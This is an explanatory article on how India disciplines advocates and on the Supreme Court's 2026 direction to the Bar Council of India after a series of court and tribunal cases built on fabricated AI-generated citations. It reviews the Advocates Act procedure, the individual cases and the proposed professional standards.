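# The Indian Supreme Court's July 2026 direction to the Bar Council of India on AI-fabricated citations by advocates

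## How lawyers are disciplined in India, and what a fabricated citation is

On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court of India, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), held that an advocate who cites AI-generated judgments without verifying them commits misconduct. It directed the Bar Council of India, the national body that sets standards of conduct for advocates, to form a committee, prescribe a guiding principle to prevent the practice, and set the disciplinary action for breaches. The court fixed no penalty itself, and Indian law leaves that mostly to the profession's own councils.

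### The bar councils

An advocate is a lawyer whose name is on the roll of a State Bar Council. *The Advocates Act, 1961* (India Code) provides for one council in each state or group of states. Local advocates elect fifteen to twenty-five of its members, depending on the size of the electorate, and the Advocate-General, the state's chief law officer, usually has a seat too. Each State Bar Council then elects one of its members to the Bar Council of India, where the Attorney-General and Solicitor-General of India also have seats. Most of the people who run the disciplinary system are therefore elected, directly or indirectly, by other advocates.

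A State Bar Council enrols advocates and decides complaints of misconduct against them. The Bar Council of India sets the standards of conduct and the disciplinary procedure, supervises the state councils and hears appeals from their disciplinary committees.

Bar councils supervise a very large profession. The law ministry has told the upper house of Parliament that India has 2,013,081 registered lawyers, according to LatestLaws' *Only 20 Lakhs Advocates Are Registered in India* (a lakh is 100,000). *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026) gives a lower figure of roughly 1.8 million. The ministry's total adds up state rolls from different dates, which LawChakra's *20 Lakh Advocates in India* lists individually, including 400,016 advocates in Uttar Pradesh, 149,655 in Delhi and 1,422 in Meghalaya. Because the Act caps each state bar council at twenty-five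 elected members, whatever the state's size, Uttar Pradesh has about 16,000 advocates for each elected member.

### From complaint to penalty

A disciplinary case begins under section 35 of the Advocates Act, which requires a State Bar Council to refer the case to its disciplinary committee when, "on receipt of a complaint or otherwise", it has reason to believe that an advocate on its roll is guilty of professional or other misconduct. The words "or otherwise" allow the council to act without a complaint from a client or an opponent, for example when a court refers an advocate's conduct to it for disciplinary proceedings.

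Only the council can bring an advocate before the committee. The Supreme Court made this point in *Supreme Court Bar Association vs. Union of India* (1998), the leading decision on who may suspend a lawyer, drawing on an earlier seven-judge ruling. The council receives the complaint and starts proceedings only if it finds reason to believe it. This protects advocates from vexatious clients, but it also allows a reluctant council to decline to act before proceedings begin.

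Once it has the case, the committee fixes a hearing and notifies both the advocate and the Advocate-General, who may appear. It can summon witnesses, examine them on oath and demand documents, much as a civil court can. Under the Bar Council of India's procedural rules, which the Supreme Court set out in 1998, the hearing should ordinarily take place within thirty days of the reference. The committee normally decides on documents and affidavits, but if justice requires cross-examination or oral evidence, it follows civil trial procedure as far as possible. Documents and affidavits seem well suited to establishing whether a cited judgment exists, but the committee may need witnesses to establish how the citation got into the filing and what the advocate knew.

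Under Section 35, the committee can then dismiss the complaint, reprimand the advocate, suspend the advocate from practice for as long as it thinks fit, or remove the advocate's name from the roll. A suspension by any state's council bars the advocate from practising before any court or authority in India. The council also records a reprimand or suspension against the advocate's name on the roll.

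The committee cannot fine an advocate, though it can make an order about the costs of its proceedings. A 2025 draft amendment to the Act would have added a fine of Rs 5 lakh (500,000 rupees) in serious disciplinary cases. The Bar Council of India removed the fine from its own draft, as LiveLaw's *Women Representation, Increase In Enrolment Fee, Bar On Foreign Law Firms* reported. The council published that draft on 18 July 2026, just over two weeks after the Supreme Court's direction, and took comments until the end of the month, according to SCC Online's *BCI Releases Draft Advocates (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026).

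### Deadlines, appeals and missing figures

Section 36B gives the state disciplinary committee one year to finish a case, counted from the day the complaint arrives or, if the council acted on its own initiative, from the day it began proceedings. For a complaint received on the day of the July 2026 ruling, the deadline would be July 2027. If the committee misses the deadline, the case passes to the Bar Council of India, which can impose the same penalties and has no deadline under section 36B. The Bar Council of India can also take over a pending state case at any time under section 36.

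"Any person aggrieved" by the state committee's order, or the Advocate-General, can appeal to the Bar Council of India under section 37 within sixty days of learning of the order. An advocate whom the committee clears may therefore still have to defend the result. The national council's disciplinary committee can change the punishment, but it must hear the affected person before making the order worse for them. Section 38 allows a further appeal to the Supreme Court, also within sixty days, on the facts as well as the law. Filing an appeal does not pause the penalty, so a suspended advocate cannot appear in court unless the committee or the appellate body grants a stay.

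No official body appears to publish a national count of disciplinary cases or of how long they take. The data should exist, because the procedural rules require each State Bar Council to send the Bar Council of India a quarterly statement of the complaints received and the stage each has reached. *Supreme Court Directs Bar Council Of India To Audit Disciplinary System* (Mittal, 2026) reports that in early July 2026, separately from the ruling on AI citations, the Court ordered a performance audit of the disciplinary machinery at both levels. LiveLaw's *Following Supreme Court Verdict, BCI To Audit State Bar Councils' Disciplinary Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the Bar Council of India proposed a meeting for the following week to set up expert committees for the audit and the Court's other directions. Claims that the councils are slow or lenient will rest on individual cases until an audit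 produces numbers.

### Who writes the conduct rules

Section 49(1)(c) of the Advocates Act empowers the Bar Council of India to make rules on "the standards of professional conduct and etiquette to be observed by advocates". Such rules, including any on AI citations, have no effect until the Chief Justice of India approves them.

Other powers in the India Code text do not carry that condition. The Bar Council can make rules on disciplinary procedure and set "general principles for guidance of State Bar Councils". Under section 48B it can also give directions to a State Bar Council, which must comply. These powers cover how the councils handle cases, while a new standard of conduct for advocates falls under section 49(1)(c). The central government can also make rules under section 49A, and these prevail over any conflicting bar council rule.

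The current standards are in Part VI, Chapter II of the rules that the Bar Council of India (1975) made under this power. They begin with an advocate's duties to the court, which include behaving with dignity, respecting the court and staying away from cases in which a close relative is the judge. Rule 3 forbids influencing a court's decision "by any illegal or improper means". Rule 4 requires an advocate to restrain a client from sharp practice, and adds that the advocate is not a "mere mouth-piece of the client".

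None of those provisions mentions checking that a judgment exists. When the council wrote them, an advocate who cited a case had normally found it in a book. Rule 3 is probably the closest fit, but it reads more naturally as a ban on approaching judges privately, which its next sentence forbids outright, than as a rule about careless research. The preamble is broader. It describes the advocate as an officer of the court and says the listed duties do not exclude others that are "equally imperative though not specifically mentioned". A disciplinary committee could already rely on that sentence, but it does not specify how much checking is enough.

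### What a court can do by itself

A judge who discovers a false citation can order costs or criticise the advocate by name in the written order, without waiting for a bar council. Neither measure affects the advocate's right to practise, although a published rebuke can seriously damage a career.

Contempt of court is the more severe sanction. The Supreme Court and the High Courts have inherent power to fine or imprison people for conduct that interferes with the administration of justice. In the Mahipal Singh Rana case, according to the Supreme Court, a High Court fined an advocate for contempt and directed the Bar Council of Uttar Pradesh to begin misconduct proceedings against him. The two steps are separate because of an earlier dispute over one lawyer's punishment.

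In 1995 the Supreme Court convicted an advocate, Vinay Chandra Mishra, of criminal contempt for using insulting and threatening language to a court. It sentenced him to six weeks in prison, suspended for four years, and banned him from practice for three years. The Supreme Court Bar Association challenged the ban, and in 1998 a five-judge bench overruled that part of the 1995 decision.

The bench reasoned that contempt and professional misconduct are separate charges, heard in different forums under different procedures. A court trying contempt decides whether the conduct obstructed justice, and does not directly consider whether the advocate broke professional standards. Parliament had given only the bar councils the power to suspend or strike off an advocate, using a procedure close to that of a trial. Article 142 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make any order necessary for "complete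 justice" in a case before it, but the Court held that it cannot use this power to ignore a statute that deals expressly with the subject. The Court also could not use its appellate power under section 38, because no bar council had considered Mishra's conduct and so there was no decision to appeal.

The bench allowed one exception. If a court refers an advocate to a bar council and the council fails to act, the Supreme Court may send for the council's records and, after hearing the advocate, impose a punishment itself. High Courts cannot do this, so a High Court whose referral goes unanswered must rely on the Supreme Court or the Bar Council of India to step in. The judges plainly did not expect to need the exception, as they saw no reason to assume that the councils "would not rise to the occasion".

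Courts also kept two narrower powers. A court may refuse to let an advocate who is in contempt appear before it until the advocate has purged the contempt, usually by apologising and complying. The Supreme Court can withdraw the status of advocate-on-record, which qualifies an advocate to file cases there, because the Court grants that status. In *In Re: Mohit Chaudhary* (2017), it barred an advocate from acting as an advocate-on-record for one month after holding him in contempt over his allegations against the Court's registry. An advocate who loses the status can still practise in other courts and tribunals.

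This helps explain the form of the July direction. The Supreme Court could declare that citing unverified AI-generated judgments is misconduct, but it could not suspend anyone for it in the first instance.

### False authorities

Indian courts rely on precedent, so advocates support a point of law with earlier judgments and cite where each one is published. For example, "(2019) 16 SCC 528" refers to page 528 of volume 16 for 2019 of *Supreme Court Cases*, a series of law reports. Anyone with access to the reports can look it up.

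A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Citations follow a rigid pattern and are common in the models' training text, so a model can produce party names, a year, a volume and a page number that look right together. Nothing in this process checks that the judgment exists. False output that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination. Linking the model to a legal database reduces the problem, but the model can still misquote or misdescribe what the search returns. Sudipto Ghosh, who founded InLegalLLaMA, a language model for Indian law, told Pandit and Zaffar that such systems can still give confident but incorrect answers if nobody verifies them. Garfield, an AI-driven law firm that the English solicitors' regulator authorised in 2025, uses a system that cannot propose case law at all, according to the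 regulator's statement quoted in the July ruling.

The dispute behind that ruling supplies good specimens. It began in the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT), which decides insolvency cases. A lender applies to the NCLT against a company that has not paid. If the tribunal finds a debt and a default, it admits the application, appoints an interim resolution professional and declares a moratorium. Appeals go to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT) and from there to the Supreme Court. In August 2024 the NCLT admitted a bank's application in an order that relied on several supposed precedents, and the Supreme Court later checked them. (The bank said that its counsel had cited none of them and that they came from the tribunal's own research.)

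One of them, *ICICI Bank Ltd. v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate Ltd.*, was a fabricated citation because the judgment does not exist. *Everest Kento Cylinders Ltd. v. Union of India* is real, and the tribunal gave the correct reference, but it attributed an invented passage to the judgment. The tribunal cited *State Bank of India v. M/s Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure Ltd.* under a reference that belongs to a different case, *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*, and also quoted a paragraph that does not exist.

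An advocate can also cite a real judgment, and even quote it accurately, for something it does not hold. Lawyers did this long before AI, because they read too quickly or too hopefully. A language model can do it too, for example by summarising the losing side's argument as if the court had accepted it.

Fabricated citations are the easiest to detect, because a search of the law reports usually settles the matter in minutes. A careful checker searches by party names as well as by reference, since a typing error can make a genuine judgment seem not to exist. An invented passage attributed to a real judgment is harder to catch, because the search finds the case and only someone who opens the judgment and looks for the quoted words will find them missing. It is therefore more dangerous for an advocate who checks only that each case exists.

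Checking that a citation exists is easy, but someone has to do it. The NCLAT repeated the NCLT's list of authorities in its September 2025 judgment without noticing anything wrong, and the Supreme Court remarked that courts and tribunals "implicitly trust lawyers" about the precedents they cite. Pandit and Zaffar reported Chief Justice Surya Kant's observation that AI is adding to the work of court staff, who must now confirm that citations exist before a case can proceed.

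A real judgment cited for the wrong point is the hardest to catch because no database search will expose it. The reader has to read the judgment, separate what the court decided from what it said in passing, and compare that with the advocate's claim. Competent lawyers often disagree about whether a judgment supports a claim, and a disciplinary committee would have to decide whether the advocate had misled the court or merely argued a weak point.

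## Fabricated citations in Indian courts up to February 2026

Indian judges warned about invented case law before anyone found it in an Indian decision. In 2023 Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court refused to rely on ChatGPT responses that the shoe brand Christian Louboutin had submitted, and noted that chatbots can produce fictional cases, according to ThePrint's *Delhi HC junks plea crafted by ChatGPT with fake quotes & cases*. In March 2025 Justice B.R. Gavai, who became Chief Justice of India later that year, gave a similar warning in a speech in Nairobi. By then a tribunal and a trial court in Bengaluru had each relied on authorities that do not exist.

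### Judges and tax officials

The tribunal case, *Buckeye Trust Vs. PCIT-2 Bangalore* (2024), concerned a family trust. Its founder had given it partnership interests and company shares worth Rs 669 crore (6.69 billion rupees), and it declared no income. A tax officer accepted the return, a senior commissioner overruled the officer, and the trust appealed to the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal. One question was whether an interest in a partnership counts as "shares", which can be taxable when received for nothing. On 30 December 2024 the tribunal's Bengaluru bench held that it does, and cited four authorities in support.

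Mint's *ChatGPT hallucinations* reported that two of the four cases, *K. Rukmani Ammal v. K. Balakrishnan* and *S. Gurunarayana v. S. Narasimhulu*, do not appear in court archives. The reference given for *Sudhir Gopi v. Usha Gopi* leads to a different case, *K. Subba Rao v. State of Telangana*. *CIT v. Raman Chettiar* is real, but it is about a family that did not file a tax return, not partnership interests.

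The order also looks unfinished. One paragraph ends with the drafting note "this para will go at last", and a table comparing shares and securities gives the example of someone buying "100 shares of Apple stock". These passages might be the result of chatbot use or ordinary haste.

On 7 January 2025 the tribunal withdrew the order on its own initiative because of "inadvertent errors", which it did not identify. Nobody has established who introduced the cases. One of Mint's sources said that the tax department's representative had found them with ChatGPT and that the bench copied them without checking. Mint could not confirm this, and noted that tribunal members sometimes add authorities themselves. *Phantom Precedents* (Dhankar, 2025) argued that the withdrawal was itself unlawful, because the Income Tax Act lets the tribunal correct an obvious mistake but not recall a whole order and rehear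 the case.

The judicial member who had written the withdrawn order was due to sit again at the rehearing, so the trust went to the Karnataka High Court. In August 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna remarked that the order appeared, at first sight, to be "artificial intelligence driven", and halted proceedings before that member, as Moneylife's *'AI-driven' Tribunal Order Sparks Bias Fears* (2025) reported. The tribunal's president then moved the case to another bench.

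That bench dismissed the trust's appeal again on 12 February 2026, in the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal's second *Buckeye Trust Vs. PCIT-2 Bangalore* (2026). It did so because the first tax officer had made no proper enquiry, but it left the trust free to argue the tax question in a fresh assessment. The episode delayed the trust's case by more than a year.

The trial court's order came about a month before the tribunal's. Mantri Infrastructure and other borrowers had sued the finance company Sammaan Capital and other lenders in a Bengaluru civil court, and the lenders argued that the dispute belonged in the commercial court. In November 2024 the civil judge rejected that argument, relying on two supposed Supreme Court decisions. ThePrint's report on a January 2025 hearing also mentioned a High Court judgment. The lenders' counsel searched for the decisions and found nothing.

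On 24 March 2025, Justice R. Devdas of the Karnataka High Court ruled for the lenders. According to SCC Online, he sent his order to the High Court's Chief Justice for action against the trial judge. This was the most serious step any court took over a false citation in this period. The outcome does not appear to be public.

Tax officers made the same mistake. The National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses returns without meeting the taxpayer, put KMG Wires' income at Rs 27.91 crore, although the company had declared Rs 3.09 crore. The assessing officer relied on three decisions that the Bombay High Court said "do not exist at all", as quoted in Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer*. When the company challenged the assessment, the department called the references an error and said the officer had already rectified it.

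The judges were not satisfied with that, and in October 2025 they quashed the assessment, the tax demand and a proposed penalty, and sent the matter back. They also told the officer to give the company at least seven days to answer any judgments cited against it, according to LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment* (2025). The assessment had other defects. The company complained that the officer had overlooked a supplier's reply confirming about Rs 2.16 crore of purchases, and the court agreed that the officer had never explained how some of the figures were reached. It is therefore hard to tell whether the court would have quashed the assessment for the false citations alone.

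In *MS J M Jain Prop Sh Jeetmal Choraria versus Union of India*, the Delhi High Court later warned tax departments in general that they must take full responsibility for any AI-generated judgments they cite.

In January 2026 the Gujarat High Court dismissed an appeal against a customs order that contained fake citations. A customs officer had made the order on 8 October 2025, two days after the KMG Wires judgment, penalising a man over a consignment of natural diamonds declared as lab-grown to attract a lower tariff. In September 2026 the Supreme Court of India, in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v Union of India and Another* (2026), checked the officer's authorities one by one and found that some did not exist or had fake citations.

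### Litigants and advocates

In September 2025 the Greenopolis Welfare Association, which described itself as a homebuyers' group, asked the Delhi High Court to overturn three trial court orders. Opposing counsel noticed that the petition quoted paragraph 73 of a 27-paragraph Supreme Court judgment from 1972, in the litigation between Raj Narain and Indira Gandhi. The quoted passage was invented. The petition also quoted real words from paragraph 2 of *Dalip Singh v. State of UP* but cited them to paragraph 21, a mistake a careless person could easily have made.

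In *Greenopolis Welfare Association versus Narender Singh and Ors* (2025), the opposing side told the Delhi High Court that some of the precedents cited and some of the quoted portions did not exist. Its lawyers talked of contempt and perjury, and ThePrint reported that Justice Girish Kathpalia called such use of AI "impermissible" in court and a cause of serious concern. His signed order is much milder. It notes the opposing side's submission and its plan to "take appropriate steps", then lets the association withdraw its petition. The order contains no finding about AI, no costs and no referral to a bar council.

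Mohammed Yasin, a film producer without a lawyer, was defending Heart and Soul Entertainment in a dispute over a Mumbai flat. His written submissions relied on a case called *Jyoti v. Elegant Associates*, but he supplied neither a reference nor a copy. Justice Milind Sathaye of the Bombay High Court and his law clerks searched for the case and could not find it. *Bombay High Court Pulls Litigant For 'Dumping' On It Unverified, AI-Generated Submissions* (Benwal, 2026) reports that the judge also noticed green tick-boxes, bullet points and repetition, and concluded that Yasin had used ChatGPT or a similar tool. The missing case was much stronger evidence of this than the formatting, since plenty of people write in bullet points.

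On 7 January 2026 Justice Sathaye ordered Yasin to pay Rs 50,000 to the High Court employees' medical fund. SCC Online's *Bombay HC imposes Rs 50,000 costs on litigant for unverified AI-Generated Submissions* (2026) reported that he also restored an eviction order over the flat. He welcomed the use of AI for research if the user checks the results, but warned that an advocate who filed unchecked AI output might face the "even stricter action" of referral to the Bar Council.

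Yasin went to the Supreme Court, where he denied having cited the case. On 20 March 2026, in *Heart and Soul Entertainment Ltd. versus Deepak S/o Shivkumar Bahry* (2026), two judges declined to decide whether he had. They removed the High Court's criticism from the record "as a matter of indulgence", but remarked that the "menace is rampant in all Courts now". They did not mention the Rs 50,000 in their short order.

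In November 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to examine alleged AI-generated authorities in *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara*. On 13 February 2026 Justices B.V. Nagarathna and Ujjal Bhuyan heard another petition in which, according to opposing counsel, one cited judgment did not exist and others did not contain the words quoted from them. The petitioner's counsel said he had drafted the petition himself and had taken the judgments from articles on websites. LiveLaw's *Lawyer Has Duty To Cross-Verify* (2026) reported that Justice Bhuyan told him a lawyer has a duty to check such material before relying on it. Justice Nagarathna said he should read the original judgments, and asked the president of the Supreme Court Bar Association to hold a conference on the problem. The judges accepted counsel's apology and dismissed the petition, and LiveLaw reported no penalty.

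If counsel's explanation was true, he may never have used a chatbot, although an AI system may have written the articles. AI use is also uncertain in the other cases, where nobody appears to have publicly admitted it and the judges mostly inferred it because the cited judgments could not be found. This uncertainty may matter less for discipline than it seems, because an advocate who cites a non-existent judgment has failed to check it, wherever it came from.

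Four days later Chief Justice Surya Kant, sitting with Justices Nagarathna and Joymalya Bagchi, called it "absolutely uncalled for" that some lawyers had started using AI to draft petitions. Justice Nagarathna mentioned a citation to a nonexistent case, "Mercy v. Mankind", and the Chief Justice said that a series of such judgments had come up before another judge of the Court. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Raises Concerns Over Lawyers Using AI-Generated Fake Citations* (2026) reported these remarks, which were oral and created no rule. They went further than Justice Sathaye, who objected only to using AI results without checking them.

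### Rules for judges, suggestions for lawyers

The first formal rules covered the courts' own use of AI. In July 2025 the Kerala High Court issued a policy for the state's district judges and their staff, including interns and law clerks. Bar & Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* describes it as the first such policy in India. Judges may not use AI to reach findings or write judgments, and judges and staff should avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek unless the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved them. Judges must check every citation, even those from approved tools, including legal databases that use AI to summarise results. Courts must also record each use of AI and how a person verified the output.

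A rule like this might have prevented the Bengaluru civil judge's error, had it applied in Karnataka. A judge or employee who breaks the rule faces disciplinary action, but the rule does not require advocates to check anything.

Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* criticised the policy for this gap, because false authorities often reach courts through lawyers' filings. It also questions whether district judges could catch them unaided, citing a study of more than 1,700 district courts in which the median workload was 4,270 cases per judge per year. The cases above support this concern. Opposing lawyers exposed the false authorities in Sammaan Capital, Greenopolis and the February 2026 petition. In Heart and Soul, a High Court judge found the problem, with law clerks to help him search.

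In November 2025, the Supreme Court's research centre published *White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed how courts in India and abroad use AI, included a section on fake citations, and recommended ethics committees, in-house tools, disclosure requirements and training. According to LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*, the paper treated hallucination as a problem that had already occurred in India, and its examples included a Karnataka trial court and an income tax matter.

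The paper covers only the courts and excludes AI use in the wider legal profession. It does include guidelines for lawyers, but they take up about one of its more than eighty pages. It calls them "suggestive", and an advocate who ignored them would have broken no rule.

### Why no advocate faced a bar council

None of these incidents appears to have led to bar council discipline. One reason is that many of the people responsible were not practising advocates, including trial judges, whom High Courts supervise, and tax and customs officers, who answer to their departments. Yasin, who represented his side himself, had no licence to practise. He was also the only person in these cases whom a court ordered to pay for a false citation.

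The remaining two cases are the Greenopolis petition and the petition of 13 February 2026, both submitted by advocates. Neither appears to have led to a referral. A State Bar Council could have acted without one, on a complaint from the opposing parties or on the press reports. The Greenopolis lawyers had promised further steps, but no disciplinary case seems to have followed.

They had little in the conduct rules to rely on, and the judges in both cases had treated the matter as deserving a warning. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Gummadi Usha Rani* on 27 February 2026. It described reliance on non-existent judgments as possible misconduct rather than a mere error of law, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing "AI-Generated Fake Judgments", Terms It Misconduct* (2026).

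## The Andhra Pradesh property case and the first request to the Bar Council

*Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* began in 2019 as a dispute over land in Vijayawada, a city in Andhra Pradesh. The plaintiffs asked a junior civil judge for a permanent injunction against Gummadi Usha Rani and a second defendant. One issue was whether the land in the suit lay inside property that the first defendant had bought under a 1989 deed.

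To settle a question like that, a court can appoint an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects the site and reports back. The trial court refused to appoint one in May 2023. The defendants went to the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which reversed the refusal in December 2024 and told the commissioner to take a local surveyor along. When the report arrived in July 2025, the defendants objected to it, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and left the surveyor out. The plaintiffs denied this and accused the defendants of concealing that the first defendant had divided the property and signed a sale deed.

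On 19 August 2025 the trial judge rejected the objections. She held that a commissioner's report is one piece of evidence among others, that a bare allegation of collusion could not justify striking it out, and that the defendants could test it by cross-examination at trial. In support she cited four cases that do not exist, each with a reference to *Supreme Court Cases*: *Subramani v. M. Natarajan*, *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy*, *Lakshmi Devi v. K. Prabha* and *Gajanan v. Ramdas*.

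### Who supplied the judgments

The defendants' counsel, M. Venkata Siva Teja, told the High Court that the rulings were not available under their references or the parties' names. Both higher courts reproduce one reference with the year 1071, which may only be a typing error for 1971.

On 26 September 2025 the Andhra Pradesh High Court asked the trial judge to explain. Its order of 21 January 2026, *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority*, records her answer. (The database Indian Kanoon seems to have taken that title from an English case quoted in the order. LiveLaw's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Citations Doesn't Vitiate Order If Correct Law Applied* gives the right name.) The judge said she had used an AI tool for the first time and had put the four references it displayed in her order, believing them to be genuine. After the High Court's query she searched the law journals and official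 databases and found nothing. She said she had not meant to misrepresent anything and would check authoritative sources in future.

Two press reports, Shrivastava's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026) and ThePrint's *Restriction vs regulation* (2026), say instead that a litigant had cited the judgments. The High Court's order is better evidence because it records the judge's own explanation, and she could easily have blamed one of the parties if they had given her the citations. The Supreme Court also wrote of the trial court "deploying" them.

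No advocate was at fault in the case that first brought the Bar Council of India into the matter. The council cannot discipline a sitting judge, who answers to the High Court.

### Why the High Court upheld the order

Siva Teja argued that an order based on non-existent rulings could not stand. Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari held that a non-existent citation was not a reason to overturn an order if the trial judge had correctly stated the law and applied it to the facts. The High Court would intervene only if the AI tool had led the judge to a wrong principle or a wrong application.

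He then found real law to support her conclusion. The Code of Civil Procedure makes a commissioner's report evidence in the suit and lets the parties, with the court's permission, question the commissioner in open court. In *Bandhua Mukti Morcha v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court had held that parties may dispute such a report and that the court decides how much weight to give it. In a later decision, the Court added that the report helps the court but does not bind it. The defendants could therefore still challenge the report at trial, and Justice Tilhari dismissed their petition without costs.

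This approach makes practical sense. The legal point was elementary, the suit was already six years old, and sending the matter back would probably have produced the same order with better citations. But because another judge later found real authorities, the defendants had to accept an order that had relied on false ones. The approach also works best where the law is as settled as it was here. In a harder case, nobody could say with much confidence what the trial judge would have decided without the invented authority.

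Justice Tilhari drew several of his warnings from English cases about documents filed by litigants and lawyers. In one, the solicitors' regulator listed 27 authorities cited in an appellant's papers that it could not trace. The English judge thought the regulator had wrongly criticised two of them, including a real Supreme Court case, *Osborn*, which the appellant had spelled "Osborne". In the other, a solicitor and his client had relied on 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist.

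He only advised trial judges to prefer "actual intelligence over artificial intelligence" and to use the tools with great care. He accepted the trial judge's report and proposed no action against her. Ten months earlier, by contrast, Justice Devdas of the Karnataka High Court had sent his order on the Bengaluru civil judge to his Chief Justice for action.

### The Supreme Court's order of 27 February 2026

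The defendants then sought the Supreme Court's permission to appeal. Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe took up the petition on 27 February. In their order, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), they wrote that they were troubled by how the trial court had decided the case, not by the result. A decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making", they wrote. "It would be a misconduct and legal consequence shall follow."

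Read literally, those words describe misconduct by the judge, since only judges make decisions. The order does not mention advocates who file false citations or specify the legal consequence. The bench also made its declaration "at the outset", before hearing from anyone except the defendants' lawyers, and said that it still had to examine the issue in more detail. Sindoora VNL, who represents the defendants, told Pandit and Zaffar that the Court had indicated this "might be a question of misconduct", and that it remained to be seen how far the judges would take it.

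The bench issued notices to the Attorney General, the Solicitor General and the Bar Council of India, in effect asking for their views. It appointed senior advocate Shyam Divan as amicus curiae, an independent lawyer who assists the court and represents neither side. It also barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report while the petition is pending. This temporarily gave the defendants much of what the two lower courts had refused them.

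### The oral request of 5 May

Bar and Bench's *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment* reports that at the 5 May hearing the judges told Divan they were concerned not only with regulating AI but also with the responsibility of advocates who place non-existent judgments before a court. They were also worried about research on the judge's side, and asked who should be held responsible when it goes wrong. According to Shrivastava, the judges remarked that parties cannot rely on AI-generated material and then apologise later, but said they did not want to prohibit the use of AI.

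The judges asked the Bar Council to set up a committee of experts, including people from outside the profession, and to file a report with the Court. "We are not passing any order," they added. The council's lawyer, Radhika Gautam, was in the courtroom, so the council almost certainly knew of the request, but it had no legal duty to comply. The judges may have thought a request was enough for a statutory body, but neither outlet reported a reason.

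Making the request orally also left the committee's task vague. Bar and Bench described the subject as judges and lawyers citing non-existent judgments. Shrivastava described it as the issues arising from the use of AI in court proceedings, which could include many other uses, such as transcription and translation. Neither description is authoritative because there is no written order.

The Attorney General, R. Venkataramani, said he had suggestions but wanted to speak first to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Divan suggested the white paper from the Supreme Court's research centre as a starting point, although its guidelines for lawyers are brief and voluntary. The bench said that the Court's AI committee had almost finished draft regulations for public consultation. The Court published them on 3 June (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI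 Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*).

The judges also linked the problem to India's lack of a sovereign large language model, meaning one under the country's own control. They said that reliance on open-source algorithms makes "hallucinations invariable", and suggested that India work towards a sovereign database and its own AI model.

The database is the more useful part of that idea, because neither Indian ownership nor secret code would stop a model from hallucinating. A complete, free database of genuine judgments would at least make checking easier for advocates who cannot afford commercial services. Lack of access did not cause the error in Vijayawada, however, since the trial judge discovered that her citations were false by searching existing journals and databases, but only after the High Court had asked.

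### How lawyers reacted

ThePrint quoted a dozen lawyers that week and described the Bar as divided. None of them defended citing unchecked cases, but they disagreed about whether and how much advocates should use AI, and how severely to punish those who misuse it.

Gopal Sankaranarayanan, a senior advocate, wanted "absolute liability", with penalties that include a period out of practice. He argued that lawyers have always had to check whether a judgment has been doubted or overruled, so checking that it exists adds nothing new to the job. This argument is persuasive about the duty to check but less so about the penalty, because absolute liability would treat an advocate who trusted a junior's research the same as one who invented a case on purpose. Soutik Banerjee, who practises in the Supreme Court, distinguished advocates who cite false cases unknowingly from those who use AI as part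 of sharp practice, but he thought that both mislead the court and must answer for it.

Tanveer Ahmed Mir, also a senior advocate, called for contempt notices and bans of at least three years. Courts could issue the notices, but the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in the Mishra case left bans to the bar councils in the first instance. Mir also wanted action against companies whose legal AI products supply fabricated judgments, which most of the others did not address.

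Some proposals were more practical. Rajshekhar Rao suggested that every cited source carry a QR code, as Supreme Court judgments already do. A reader could presumably use the code to go straight to the original, which would quickly expose a fabricated citation, and also an invented passage if the reader looked for it. Manu Abhishek Bhardwaj said that looking up citations in a reference book or legal database takes less than ten minutes. Percival Billimoria thought the underlying problem was ignorance, because several lawyers treat a chatbot as a searchable library of cases.

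Banerjee's suggestion came closest to what the Supreme Court later ordered. He wanted the Bar Council to write the duty to verify citations into its standards of professional conduct, as part of an advocate's duty to the court.

### The Bar Council's reply to Parliament

The Bar Council stated its own position in reply to a parliamentary query about AI in the legal profession. Bar and Bench's *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* reported the reply on 4 June, the day after the draft court regulations came out.

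The council said advocates may use AI for preliminary research, drafting help, summaries, indexing and transcription. They must independently verify every statute, precedent, quotation and legal proposition that AI generates against authoritative sources before relying on it in court. They must not upload privileged or confidential material to insecure platforms. An advocate who cites a false case in a filing cannot blame the software, because "the machine neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court".

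The council considered the Advocates Act a sufficient safeguard. Advocates whose irresponsible use of AI leads to false citations, misleading submissions or negligent pleadings may face proceedings under section 35, before a State Bar Council, or section 36, before the Bar Council of India. The council added that it has the power to issue guidance and professional standards on AI when required. It cited the February order in *Gummadi Usha Rani*. The reply came a month after the bench had asked for an expert committee, but Bar and Bench's account of the reply doesn't mention one.

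The council was right about its powers, since a disciplinary committee could already punish an advocate for a fabricated citation in 2025. Keeping the duty general also has some merit. If a rule covered only AI, an advocate might argue that the false case came from a website, as counsel did before the Supreme Court in February.

But advocates cannot tell from a power to punish what they have to do. In its reply to Parliament, the council set out their duties in stricter terms than anything in its rules, in effect drafting a standard. The council would have needed the Chief Justice's approval to give that standard the force of a conduct rule. Even guidance without that force would have given advocates notice and given the state committees a common starting point for deciding how much checking is enough.

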